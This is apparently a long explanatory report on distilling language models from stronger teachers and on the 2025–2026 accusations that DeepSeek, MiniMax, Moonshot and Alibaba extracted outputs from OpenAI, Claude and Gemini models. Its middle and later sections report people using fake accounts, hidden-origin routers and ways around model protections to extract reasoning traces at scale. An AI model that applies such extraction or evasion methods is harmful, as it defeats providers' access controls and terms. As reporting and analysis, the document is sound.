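The students had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA before this training also used one 13% of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time, so the student matched ChatGPT on this measure almost as often as ChatGPT matched itself. In one example, both explain a reinforcement learning method with an overview, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct and the student's is wrong throughout, but a crowd worker who doesn't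 know the subject would struggle to tell which is more accurate.

Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked much better than imitating its general conversations. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of Natural Questions, and trained LLaMA 13B on those alone. The model's score on Natural Questions rose from 20 to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31, whereas training on general conversations had lowered it to 15. Some of the difference between the two results is probably due to formatting, since the test requires an exact match with a short reference answer and a correct but chatty reply can fail.

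Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training, which uses roughly a thousand times more data, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use that knowledge. On this view, matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks would take either an enormous collection of answers or a better base model. They acknowledged that more sophisticated ways of collecting data might change the result.

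### What reasoning traces changed

Microsoft's Orca, released the following month, was an early sign that they might. Microsoft instructed ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers step by step, then fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on about five million ChatGPT responses and one million GPT-4 responses. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna and about the same as ChatGPT, but well below GPT-4.

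An explanation gives the student more to learn from and also teaches it to write out similar steps itself, which lets it use more computation on each problem. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a 3-billion-weight Llama model initially solved 0.8% of the school-level word problems in the GSM8K test. Training on questions and final answers raised that to 3.4%, while training on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash raised it to between 52% and 55%. The near-zero starting score suggests that the model was also failing to answer in the expected form, but the answer-only training should have fixed much of that. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the student scored only 12–16% after training on the same traces, compared with 11% after training on answers alone.

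The best-known evidence comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek had trained R1, a very large reasoning model, mainly by reinforcement learning. It then generated about 800,000 samples with R1 and fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them, with no reinforcement learning for the students. To find out whether a small model could have got there alone, DeepSeek also took Qwen2.5-32B and trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps. These are the percentages of problems solved at the first attempt:

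| Test | Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher in every comparison. DeepSeek designed both training runs, and a better reinforcement learning run might have narrowed the gap, but a difference of 26 points on AIME is hard to attribute to tuning. The distilled model still scored below R1 on every test. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the existing frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

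The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, shows how uneven the gains can be. It solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, three times as many as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. But it scored lower than GPT-4o on GPQA (33.8% versus 49.9%) and LiveCodeBench (16.9% versus 32.9%).

### A thousand examples or a million

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked how little training data would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They dropped questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors.

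AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The student solved 8 of them before training and 15 after, while the teacher solved 18. A technique called budget forcing raised the student's score to 17. Whenever the student is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the stop and inserts the word "Wait", which often makes the student check its work. Training on all 59,000 examples added little, while training on 1,000 chosen at random gave much worse results.

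A grading model judged only 53.6% of the answers in the training set to be correct, so the student evidently learned more about how to approach a problem than about what the answer was. The complaint about style therefore applies less clearly to reasoning traces. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that the tokens that changed most after training on long traces were mainly words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Copying a phrase in a chat answer doesn't make the student more accurate, but in a reasoning trace "wait" comes just before the model checks its work for mistakes.

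Training on a thousand examples did not give the student all of the teacher's ability. Bespoke-32B, trained on 17,000 R1 traces, scored 63.3% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's own 32B student, trained on 800,000 samples, or 47 times as many, scored 72.6%.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) went to the other extreme, running more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a training set and ending with 1.2 million examples written by QwQ-32B. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on them improved from 8.0% to 53.3% on the 2025 AIME and from 24.6% to 53.7% on GPQA Diamond. Filtering out wrong answers made no significant difference, which fits the result from *s1*. QwQ-32B was also a better teacher than R1, although R1 scores higher on these tests.

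The student did not improve on every test. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the trained student scored 10.2% and the untrained model 12.7%. But every model in the comparison scored below 13%, so the test could hardly have shown a difference.

### Does the student learn anything new?

If 1,000 examples are enough to nearly double a score, perhaps the base model had the ability already. A measure called pass@k helps to check this. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, then

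pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. Training that only makes the model more reliable raises pass@1 a lot and pass@256 very little. A rise in pass@256 means the model can now solve problems that it could almost never solve before.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this measure to DeepSeek's 7B student. Models trained with reinforcement learning had stayed within the range of what their base models could do, but the distilled model clearly outperformed its base no matter how many attempts each got. The researchers concluded that the distilled model had learned new reasoning patterns from R1.

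*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) agrees that the range grows but gives a different reason. The team trained its own student only on questions the base model could sometimes answer, compared it with DeepSeek's, and attributed the wider range of DeepSeek's student to new knowledge in its 800,000 training samples. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because leaving out the questions the base model never solved removes unfamiliar methods as well as unfamiliar facts. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) emphasises habits instead. After training on a small number of traces, its students more often tried several approaches and checked their progress, and they beat models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning.

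The claim about reinforcement learning is also disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can also extend a model's range of abilities if the training problems are chosen carefully. If so, a developer could reach the same abilities without a teacher, though distillation would be cheaper.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

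Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the limits most systematically. The team, mostly at Apple, trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and fitted a formula that predicts how well a student will do. It has the form

L_S = f(N_S, D_S, L_T)

L_S is the student's loss on ordinary text, N_S its number of weights, D_S the number of tokens it trains on, and L_T the teacher's own loss on ordinary text. The teacher's size and training affect L_S only through L_T. As the teacher improves, the student improves too at first, but past some point it gets worse, an effect called the capacity gap. The better the teacher, the further the student's predictions are from the teacher's, until the student can no longer use the improvement.

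The formula also shows that, given enough data and computing power, ordinary training does at least as well as distillation. Distillation is the better choice when the training budget is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and when the teacher already exists or has other uses. Someone who queries a commercial model always meets the second condition, since another company has paid for the teacher. But Busbridge and colleagues trained their students on the teacher's full probabilities, so the exact numbers do not apply to students trained only on its text.

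Li and colleagues found a similar effect with text. They used 7,500 problems from MATH to fine-tune students of different sizes, and varied either the length of the traces or the size of the teacher. These are average scores on five mathematics tests for the Qwen2.5 students:

| Student's weights | Short traces | Long traces | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
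| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Small students did better with short traces, while the largest gained almost 14 points from long ones. Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack background knowledge, because a 1.5-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than a general one. Mixing one long trace with every four short ones also helped, bringing the 3B student to 45.9. Small students can still learn from long traces, as DeepSeek's 1.5B student did when it reached 83.9% on MATH-500, but it had about a hundred times as many examples.

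With more capacity, a student can outperform its teacher. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a procedure that made several calls to a model for each problem, and the student had to learn to solve the problems without that procedure. A student with 1.7 billion weights stayed below the teacher whatever the researchers changed about the training, but one with 4 billion weights overtook it. Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students finish with a lower loss than their teachers, and in one comparison in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) a student outscored a weak teacher on most benchmarks. Students can do this because they also draw on their own pre-training, though none of DeepSeek's six students overtook R1.

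A larger student also has less to gain if it is already good. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that distillation raised the score of a student with 0.6 billion weights by 4.3 points on an olympiad mathematics test, made no difference for one with 4 billion, and lowered the score of one with 8 billion by a point. The 4-billion model solved only 48% of the problems, so it still had plenty of room to improve on the test.

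### Coding and computer use in 2026

Developers now care most about agents, models that carry out whole tasks on a computer. Each training example for an agent is a trajectory, a record of every command the teacher gave and what the computer returned. Developers now collect trajectories in large numbers. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a set of about 430,000, most of them from the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

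The gains can be large. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights on 71,498 trajectories of DeepSeek-V3.2 repairing software. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, rose from 22% to 64% according to the paper's abstract, or to 60% according to its introduction. The team had excluded the test's repositories from the training data.

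In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories from GLM-4.7. Its score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder set of command-line tasks. It also improved on tests that the team had held out while developing the data, rising from 9.3% to 44.0% on a finance test and from 6.8% to 47.8% on a medical one, but it gained less than four points on a programming test in several languages. These gains transferred much more broadly than those Gudibande and colleagues saw in 2023.

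Raoof and colleagues also compared five teachers. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest on the benchmarks and produced the weakest students. Was it perhaps just solving different tasks? Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, ruled that out in a similar comparison by using only tasks that all four of their teachers had solved, with 8,100 trajectories from each. The scores are for Terminal-Bench 2.0:

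| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per task | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Yang and colleagues trace the difference to how often the teacher visibly checks its work. DeepSeek-V3.2 often reads a file before editing it and checks the result afterwards, while Claude Opus 4.6 tends to go straight to the edit. About 13.4% of DeepSeek-V3.2's actions followed an inspection of the same file or folder, compared with 2.5% of Claude's. When the team left the inspection steps out of what the 32B student had to learn, its score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Even training on 2,500 failed trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a slightly better 32B student than training on Claude's 8,100 successful ones.

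A closed model whose full reasoning is hidden is probably hard to learn from, just as an expert who skips steps is. But the table also shows that these students are far behind the best agents. The 32B student of Claude Opus 4.6 scored less than a quarter as high as its teacher. Raoof and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether their trends continue with millions of trajectories.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that students' mistakes add up on long tasks because recorded trajectories cover only situations the teacher got into. In an example from *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-4.1 works steadily through a web search while its 1.7B student keeps repeating similar queries that find nothing. A student can also learn every type of action its teacher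 uses and still choose badly among them. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that a 32B coding student used all the same types of action as its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in a less varied way.

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades the student's own attempts, also has trouble with long tasks. According to *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026), early errors take the student into situations where the teacher's guidance is less useful. Replacing one of the student's actions with the teacher's improved the outcome in about 31% of attempts when the researchers picked a point where the student and teacher strongly disagreed, and in 6% when they picked a point at random.

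### Procedures pass more easily than facts

The students in these experiments gained most on problems that can be solved by reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues list scores for the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-32B, which provide a rough baseline for DeepSeek's 32B student. Relative to that baseline, the student closed 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME but only 58% on GPQA, which depends more on scientific knowledge.

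*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) separates skill from knowledge in an artificial task, where a student must recall numbers from tables and use them in a series of steps. After on-policy distillation, the student followed the steps perfectly but got most of the numbers wrong, writing 0135 where the table had 8135. The method can only grade what the student writes, and a student that doesn't know a number will rarely write it by chance. Training the student to match the teacher's own distribution, which is also the aim of fine-tuning on the teacher's text, did transfer the numbers.

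A student can learn a fact from the teacher's text only if the text contains it. A few thousand worked examples can teach a method that applies to any number of new problems, but learning a fact about Tanzania doesn't help the student learn one about Peru. This difference appears even when developers have full access to the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that stronger distillation consistently shifted a model's performance towards reasoning, while the effect on recall depended on the stage of training.

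A student may also learn to sound sure of facts it doesn't know. Gudibande and colleagues warned in 2023 that training a model on answers beyond its knowledge teaches it to guess. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reported similar behavior in students that picked up their teachers' overconfidence and made up answers to factual questions.

Whether a reasoning teacher helps depends on the task. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion weights gained 18.7 points at writing summaries from a reasoning teacher, but no measurable amount from a non-reasoning teacher of the same size. The two teachers were equally good at sorting texts into fixed categories, and their students performed about the same on that task.

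Tone, answer format, mathematical working and common coding routines are easy to transfer, provided that the base model has the background knowledge and the teacher shows its steps. Broad factual knowledge is hard to transfer, because the distiller has to ask for it piece by piece. Reliability on long tasks is also hard to transfer, and the best open students of 2026 are still far behind the strongest teachers on such tasks. A distiller who starts from a better base model needs less of both from the teacher.

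## Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI makes the more serious accusation that DeepSeek deliberately collected its models' answers, got around restrictions to do so, and used them to build competing models. American officials have repeated the accusation since January 2025, but most of the evidence behind it is still private.

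### V3, R1 and the first accusations

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released the chat model V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 a month later. It built both on the same base model and published their weights. R1's performance came close to that of o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released a few months earlier. OpenAI showed o1's users only summaries of its reasoning traces, so anyone who wanted to train on the full traces would have had to get them some other way.

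The first public clue came in December 2024, before R1, when TechCrunch reported that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. In his testimony to Congress for the America First Policy Institute, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) attributed this to the scale of DeepSeek's distillation. But a model can also pick up the habit from public text. People had been posting ChatGPT conversations online for two years, including the ShareGPT conversations that LMSYS used for Vicuna. A model that learns to predict such pages may learn that the assistant is usually called ChatGPT.

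In late January, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. According to Taipei Times (2026), Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security article that argues for sanctions, says that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed to be connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

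This was the most specific claim at the time because it concerned what particular accounts had done. But neither company has published the prompts, the volumes or the reasons for linking the accounts to DeepSeek, so outsiders can't tell whether the accounts belonged to a distiller or an ordinary heavy customer.

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI's models, but he did not go into detail, according to Fortune (2025). Asia Times reports that Howard Lutnick, soon to be commerce secretary, told the Senate that DeepSeek's low costs came from Nvidia chips bought through third countries and data from Meta's open platform. Neither the chips nor the data would show that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs.

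Some later accounts made the early claims sound firmer than they were. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, says OpenAI and Microsoft claimed in January 2025 that R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT. Bloomberg had reported only an inquiry into whether DeepSeek had taken data.

Others inferred distillation from the circumstances. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* judged it likely because of "the incentives and widely available methods", but these would apply to nearly any developer. R1's high scores don't prove distillation either. SCSP, a think tank that favours a stronger American response, estimates in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026) that R1 brought China's best models within about three points of America's on a combined benchmark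 index. It adds that such scores can't separate a company's own progress from gains due to distillation.

### The House committee's report

On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on China published a report concluding that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to build its model. The Republican press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated that DeepSeek "was trained using" material unlawfully obtained from American models, while the Democratic release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated that it "was likely trained using" such material.

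The committee had met with American industry leaders, who told it they had "high confidence" that the distillation had happened. It wrote that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels. Its main evidence on what they did with such access was a written statement from OpenAI, which made three claims:

- DeepSeek employees had got around protections in OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning.
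- They had used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data.
- R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of OpenAI's models, a kind of evidence that needs its own tests.

The committee quoted the statement but kept the full document on file, so readers can see OpenAI's conclusions but not the account records behind them. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, so it had an interest in the outcome. However, knowingly giving Congress false information can be a crime, so a written statement to a committee deserves more weight than a comment to a newspaper.

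The claim about grading could be true even if DeepSeek trained on no text written by an OpenAI model. The OpenAI model might have only picked the best of several solutions written by DeepSeek's own model. OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to develop competing models would cover such grading too.

### What DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers

DeepSeek's most detailed defence is its description of how it made R1. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version on 17 September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A longer version of the paper, dated January 2026, includes the supplementary material.

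The team first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, starting directly from V3's base model. It gave R1-Zero problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, with no worked solutions to imitate. A program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was correct and whether the text followed the required format, giving the two equal weight. R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%.

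R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the team trained R1 in several more stages:

1. Collect thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, have V3 tidy them up, and fine-tune the base model on the result.
2. Apply reinforcement learning to that model.
3. Have the new model write solutions to many more problems and keep about 600,000 correct ones.
4. Add about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other tasks, partly reused from V3's own fine-tuning data.
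5. Fine-tune on all 800,000 and apply reinforcement learning again.

DeepSeek names only its own models as sources of training text in this recipe. For one step, however, it says that "an LLM" rewrote examples in a more conversational style, without naming the model.

In the supplement, DeepSeek also states that it pre-trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It noticed that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. It denies intentionally adding synthetic data from OpenAI during the cooldown, the last phase of pre-training. Gibney (2025) reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that DeepSeek's researchers, in their exchanges with the reviewers, denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

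If the account of R1-Zero is accurate, it is a strong argument against the idea that R1 got its mathematical ability from OpenAI's traces, because R1-Zero already had nearly all of that ability. Mahmood told Congress that DeepSeek had probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples, and cited this paper. The paper describes thousands of starting examples, but attributes them to R1-Zero. The version of R1 fine-tuned on those examples scored 59.0% on AIME, lower than R1-Zero scored without any.

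But this defence is incomplete. The supplement's statement about OpenAI covers pre-training, while R1 also reused some of V3's fine-tuning data. R1 improved most over R1-Zero in following instructions and general chat. On ArenaHard, a test of answers to users' requests, the score rose from 53.6 to 92.3. If DeepSeek had used OpenAI's answers in fine-tuning, they would more likely have improved these skills than mathematics.

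Peer review could not close these gaps, because DeepSeek did not publish its training data. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", allowing others to verify and improve its algorithms. Verifying the algorithms is a good way to check whether the method works, but it can't show whether DeepSeek also used anything else. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a researcher in AI governance, calls for mandatory documentation of training data and independent audits.

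### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

Criticism in Washington quietened for most of a year, according to Asia Times. After DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025, some developers suspected that it had trained the new version on outputs from Google's Gemini, according to FDD. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work.

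Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters, who saw the memo, quote OpenAI as saying that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. According to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times, OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

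The memo describes how DeepSeek employees got access in more detail than the January 2025 statements did, but OpenAI again described its findings without publishing the records. Some of the behaviour could also have other explanations. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so an employee there would need to hide their location even to use ChatGPT for ordinary programming help. Writing code to send requests is also the normal way to use an API. The accusation therefore depends on what the employees asked and what they did with the answers, which only the two companies can know.

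John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". The passages the news agencies quote are about collecting outputs, much of it after R1's release, and do not identify a DeepSeek model trained on them. Later that month, Anthropic made a similar accusation about its Claude models.

### The agencies' list of teachers

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies state as fact that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1. They name twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3.

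The release dates don't fit. This table shows when ten of the twelve became available, next to DeepSeek's own releases:

| Month | DeepSeek's releases | Models on the agencies' list |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| December 2024 | V3 | |
| January 2025 | R1 | |
| February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 |
| March 2025 | V3-0324 | |
| April 2025 | | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview |
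| May 2025 | R1-0528 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | |

The other two names on the list, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match any OpenAI product. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Either way, at least eight of the twelve models came out too late to have helped train the original R1.

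Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain some of this. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) also records the release of V3-0324 in March 2025. DeepSeek could have trained that version on outputs from Claude 3.7, though it would have had only a few weeks to do so. It could have trained R1-0528 on outputs from Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the last version of R1, so DeepSeek can't have trained any version of R1 on their outputs. V3.1 followed GPT-5 by about two weeks, and V3.2-Exp came out on the same day as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

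So V3.2, released in December, is the first V3 model that could easily have drawn on both. If the agencies meant V3.2, they were using "V3" for a whole family of models, and their date range should have run to late 2025. They may have combined evidence from different periods under one date range. Such careless drafting wouldn't make the underlying evidence false, but the published claim can't be right as written.

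The list also omits o1 and every other model in OpenAI's o-series. OpenAI had told the House committee that DeepSeek was the first company to release a model replicating the o-series, and that DeepSeek employees had extracted reasoning from OpenAI's models. The agencies do write that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but most of the distilled abilities they list are different ones, such as legal work, creative writing and agentic functions. This adds little support for the claim that R1 learned to reason from o1.

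The passage on DeepSeek includes no account records, samples or token counts. The agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish. They may also be relying partly on what the American companies told them, in which case their advisory is not fully independent confirmation.

### What the $5.6 million covered

The agencies also call DeepSeek's "publicly quoted training costs of $5.6M" misleading, because the figure leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and covers this computing time:

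| Stage of V3's training | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price for Nvidia's H800 processor. DeepSeek wrote below the calculation that the total excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also predates R1's release, although Just Security and others have quoted roughly $6 million as the cost of R1.

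As an estimate of the final training run, the figure is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict how much computing a model of V3's size would need, and got about 2.5 million processor-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. A rougher check gives a similar picture. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

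6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The training computation, spread over 2,664,000 processor-hours, averages about 340 trillion operations per second per processor. This is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed at standard training precision, which is typical efficiency for a large training run.

Other developers calculate costs in the same way. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an American open model with 32 billion weights, gives a cost of $2.75 million at the same hourly price, but warns that such figures are incomplete. For one stage of fine-tuning, its developers tried four settings, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. These runs took almost 37,000 processor-hours in total, over seven times what DeepSeek counted for all of V3's post-training.

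The confusion came from comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 with American companies' total investment. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* calls the comparison unfair but notes that there was no substantive evidence against the figure. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 processors, but the House committee cited reports that it had used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips to develop its models.

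The agencies are right that the $5.576 million figure excludes the cost of any distilled data, but that cost would probably have been small. At the prices used earlier, 800,000 long answers would cost about $161,000, or 3% of the figure. The omission is only large if "true cost" means what OpenAI and others spent developing the teacher models. That would be a reasonable way to describe how much DeepSeek benefited, but that spending was never part of DeepSeek's training costs, and no developer includes such spending in its own.

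### Established, probable and unproven

DeepSeek did train on OpenAI's outputs in the literal sense. It admits that it trained V3's base model on web pages containing many of them, and it built R1 from that base model. Any developer that trained on a large web crawl after 2022 probably did the same, but OpenAI alleges something different.

People at DeepSeek probably also collected outputs directly from OpenAI's models and used them somewhere in their work. OpenAI has twice made this claim to Congress in writing, with details about accounts and methods, and the reports about Microsoft's researchers support it. DeepSeek's published denials concern what went into its models and don't address the account activity. Still, the case depends heavily on OpenAI's word. The House committee relied on it, and the agencies don't give their sources for the passage on DeepSeek.

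Nobody has publicly shown that those outputs went into the released versions of V3 or R1, or how much difference they made if they did. The stronger claim, that R1 owes its reasoning ability to OpenAI, is the least well supported, since R1-Zero apparently reached almost R1's level in mathematics without a teacher model. Independent auditors could check whether DeepSeek's fine-tuning data contains OpenAI's outputs by comparing it with OpenAI's account logs, but neither company has made its records public.

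## How large were the campaigns reported in 2026?

In 2026, American companies or agencies accused at least eight Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of unauthorised distillation. The largest figures come from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which reported more than 16 million exchanges in February and about 190 million in September. Outsiders can't check either count, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

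### Three developers and 16 million exchanges

Google reported the year's first figure, a small one, in February. It said a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google called this intellectual property theft and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

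Anthropic's first count, published on 23 February, was about 160 times as large. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's share was small but included some unusual requests. Its accounts had Claude grade answers against marking schemes, which supplied scores for reinforcement learning. They also asked for inoffensive ways to handle questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use the responses to teach its own models to avoid censored topics.

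Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The White House took up the accusation in a memo of 23 April, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February, so the cable may rest on Anthropic's findings. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, doubted that the White House's plan would worry Chinese developers much.

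### Alibaba and the September report

In a June letter to American senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the e-commerce company that develops the Qwen models, of running a distillation campaign against Claude. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) gives the letter's figures as 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to a Reuters story carried in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

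The September figures were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, names seven developers and gives totals for five of them. Most of the activity was aimed at Opus, a family of Claude models one level below Anthropic's best. This table puts the February and September figures together:

| Disclosed | Company | Period | Exchanges | Alleged target |
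|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, replies on censored topics |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |
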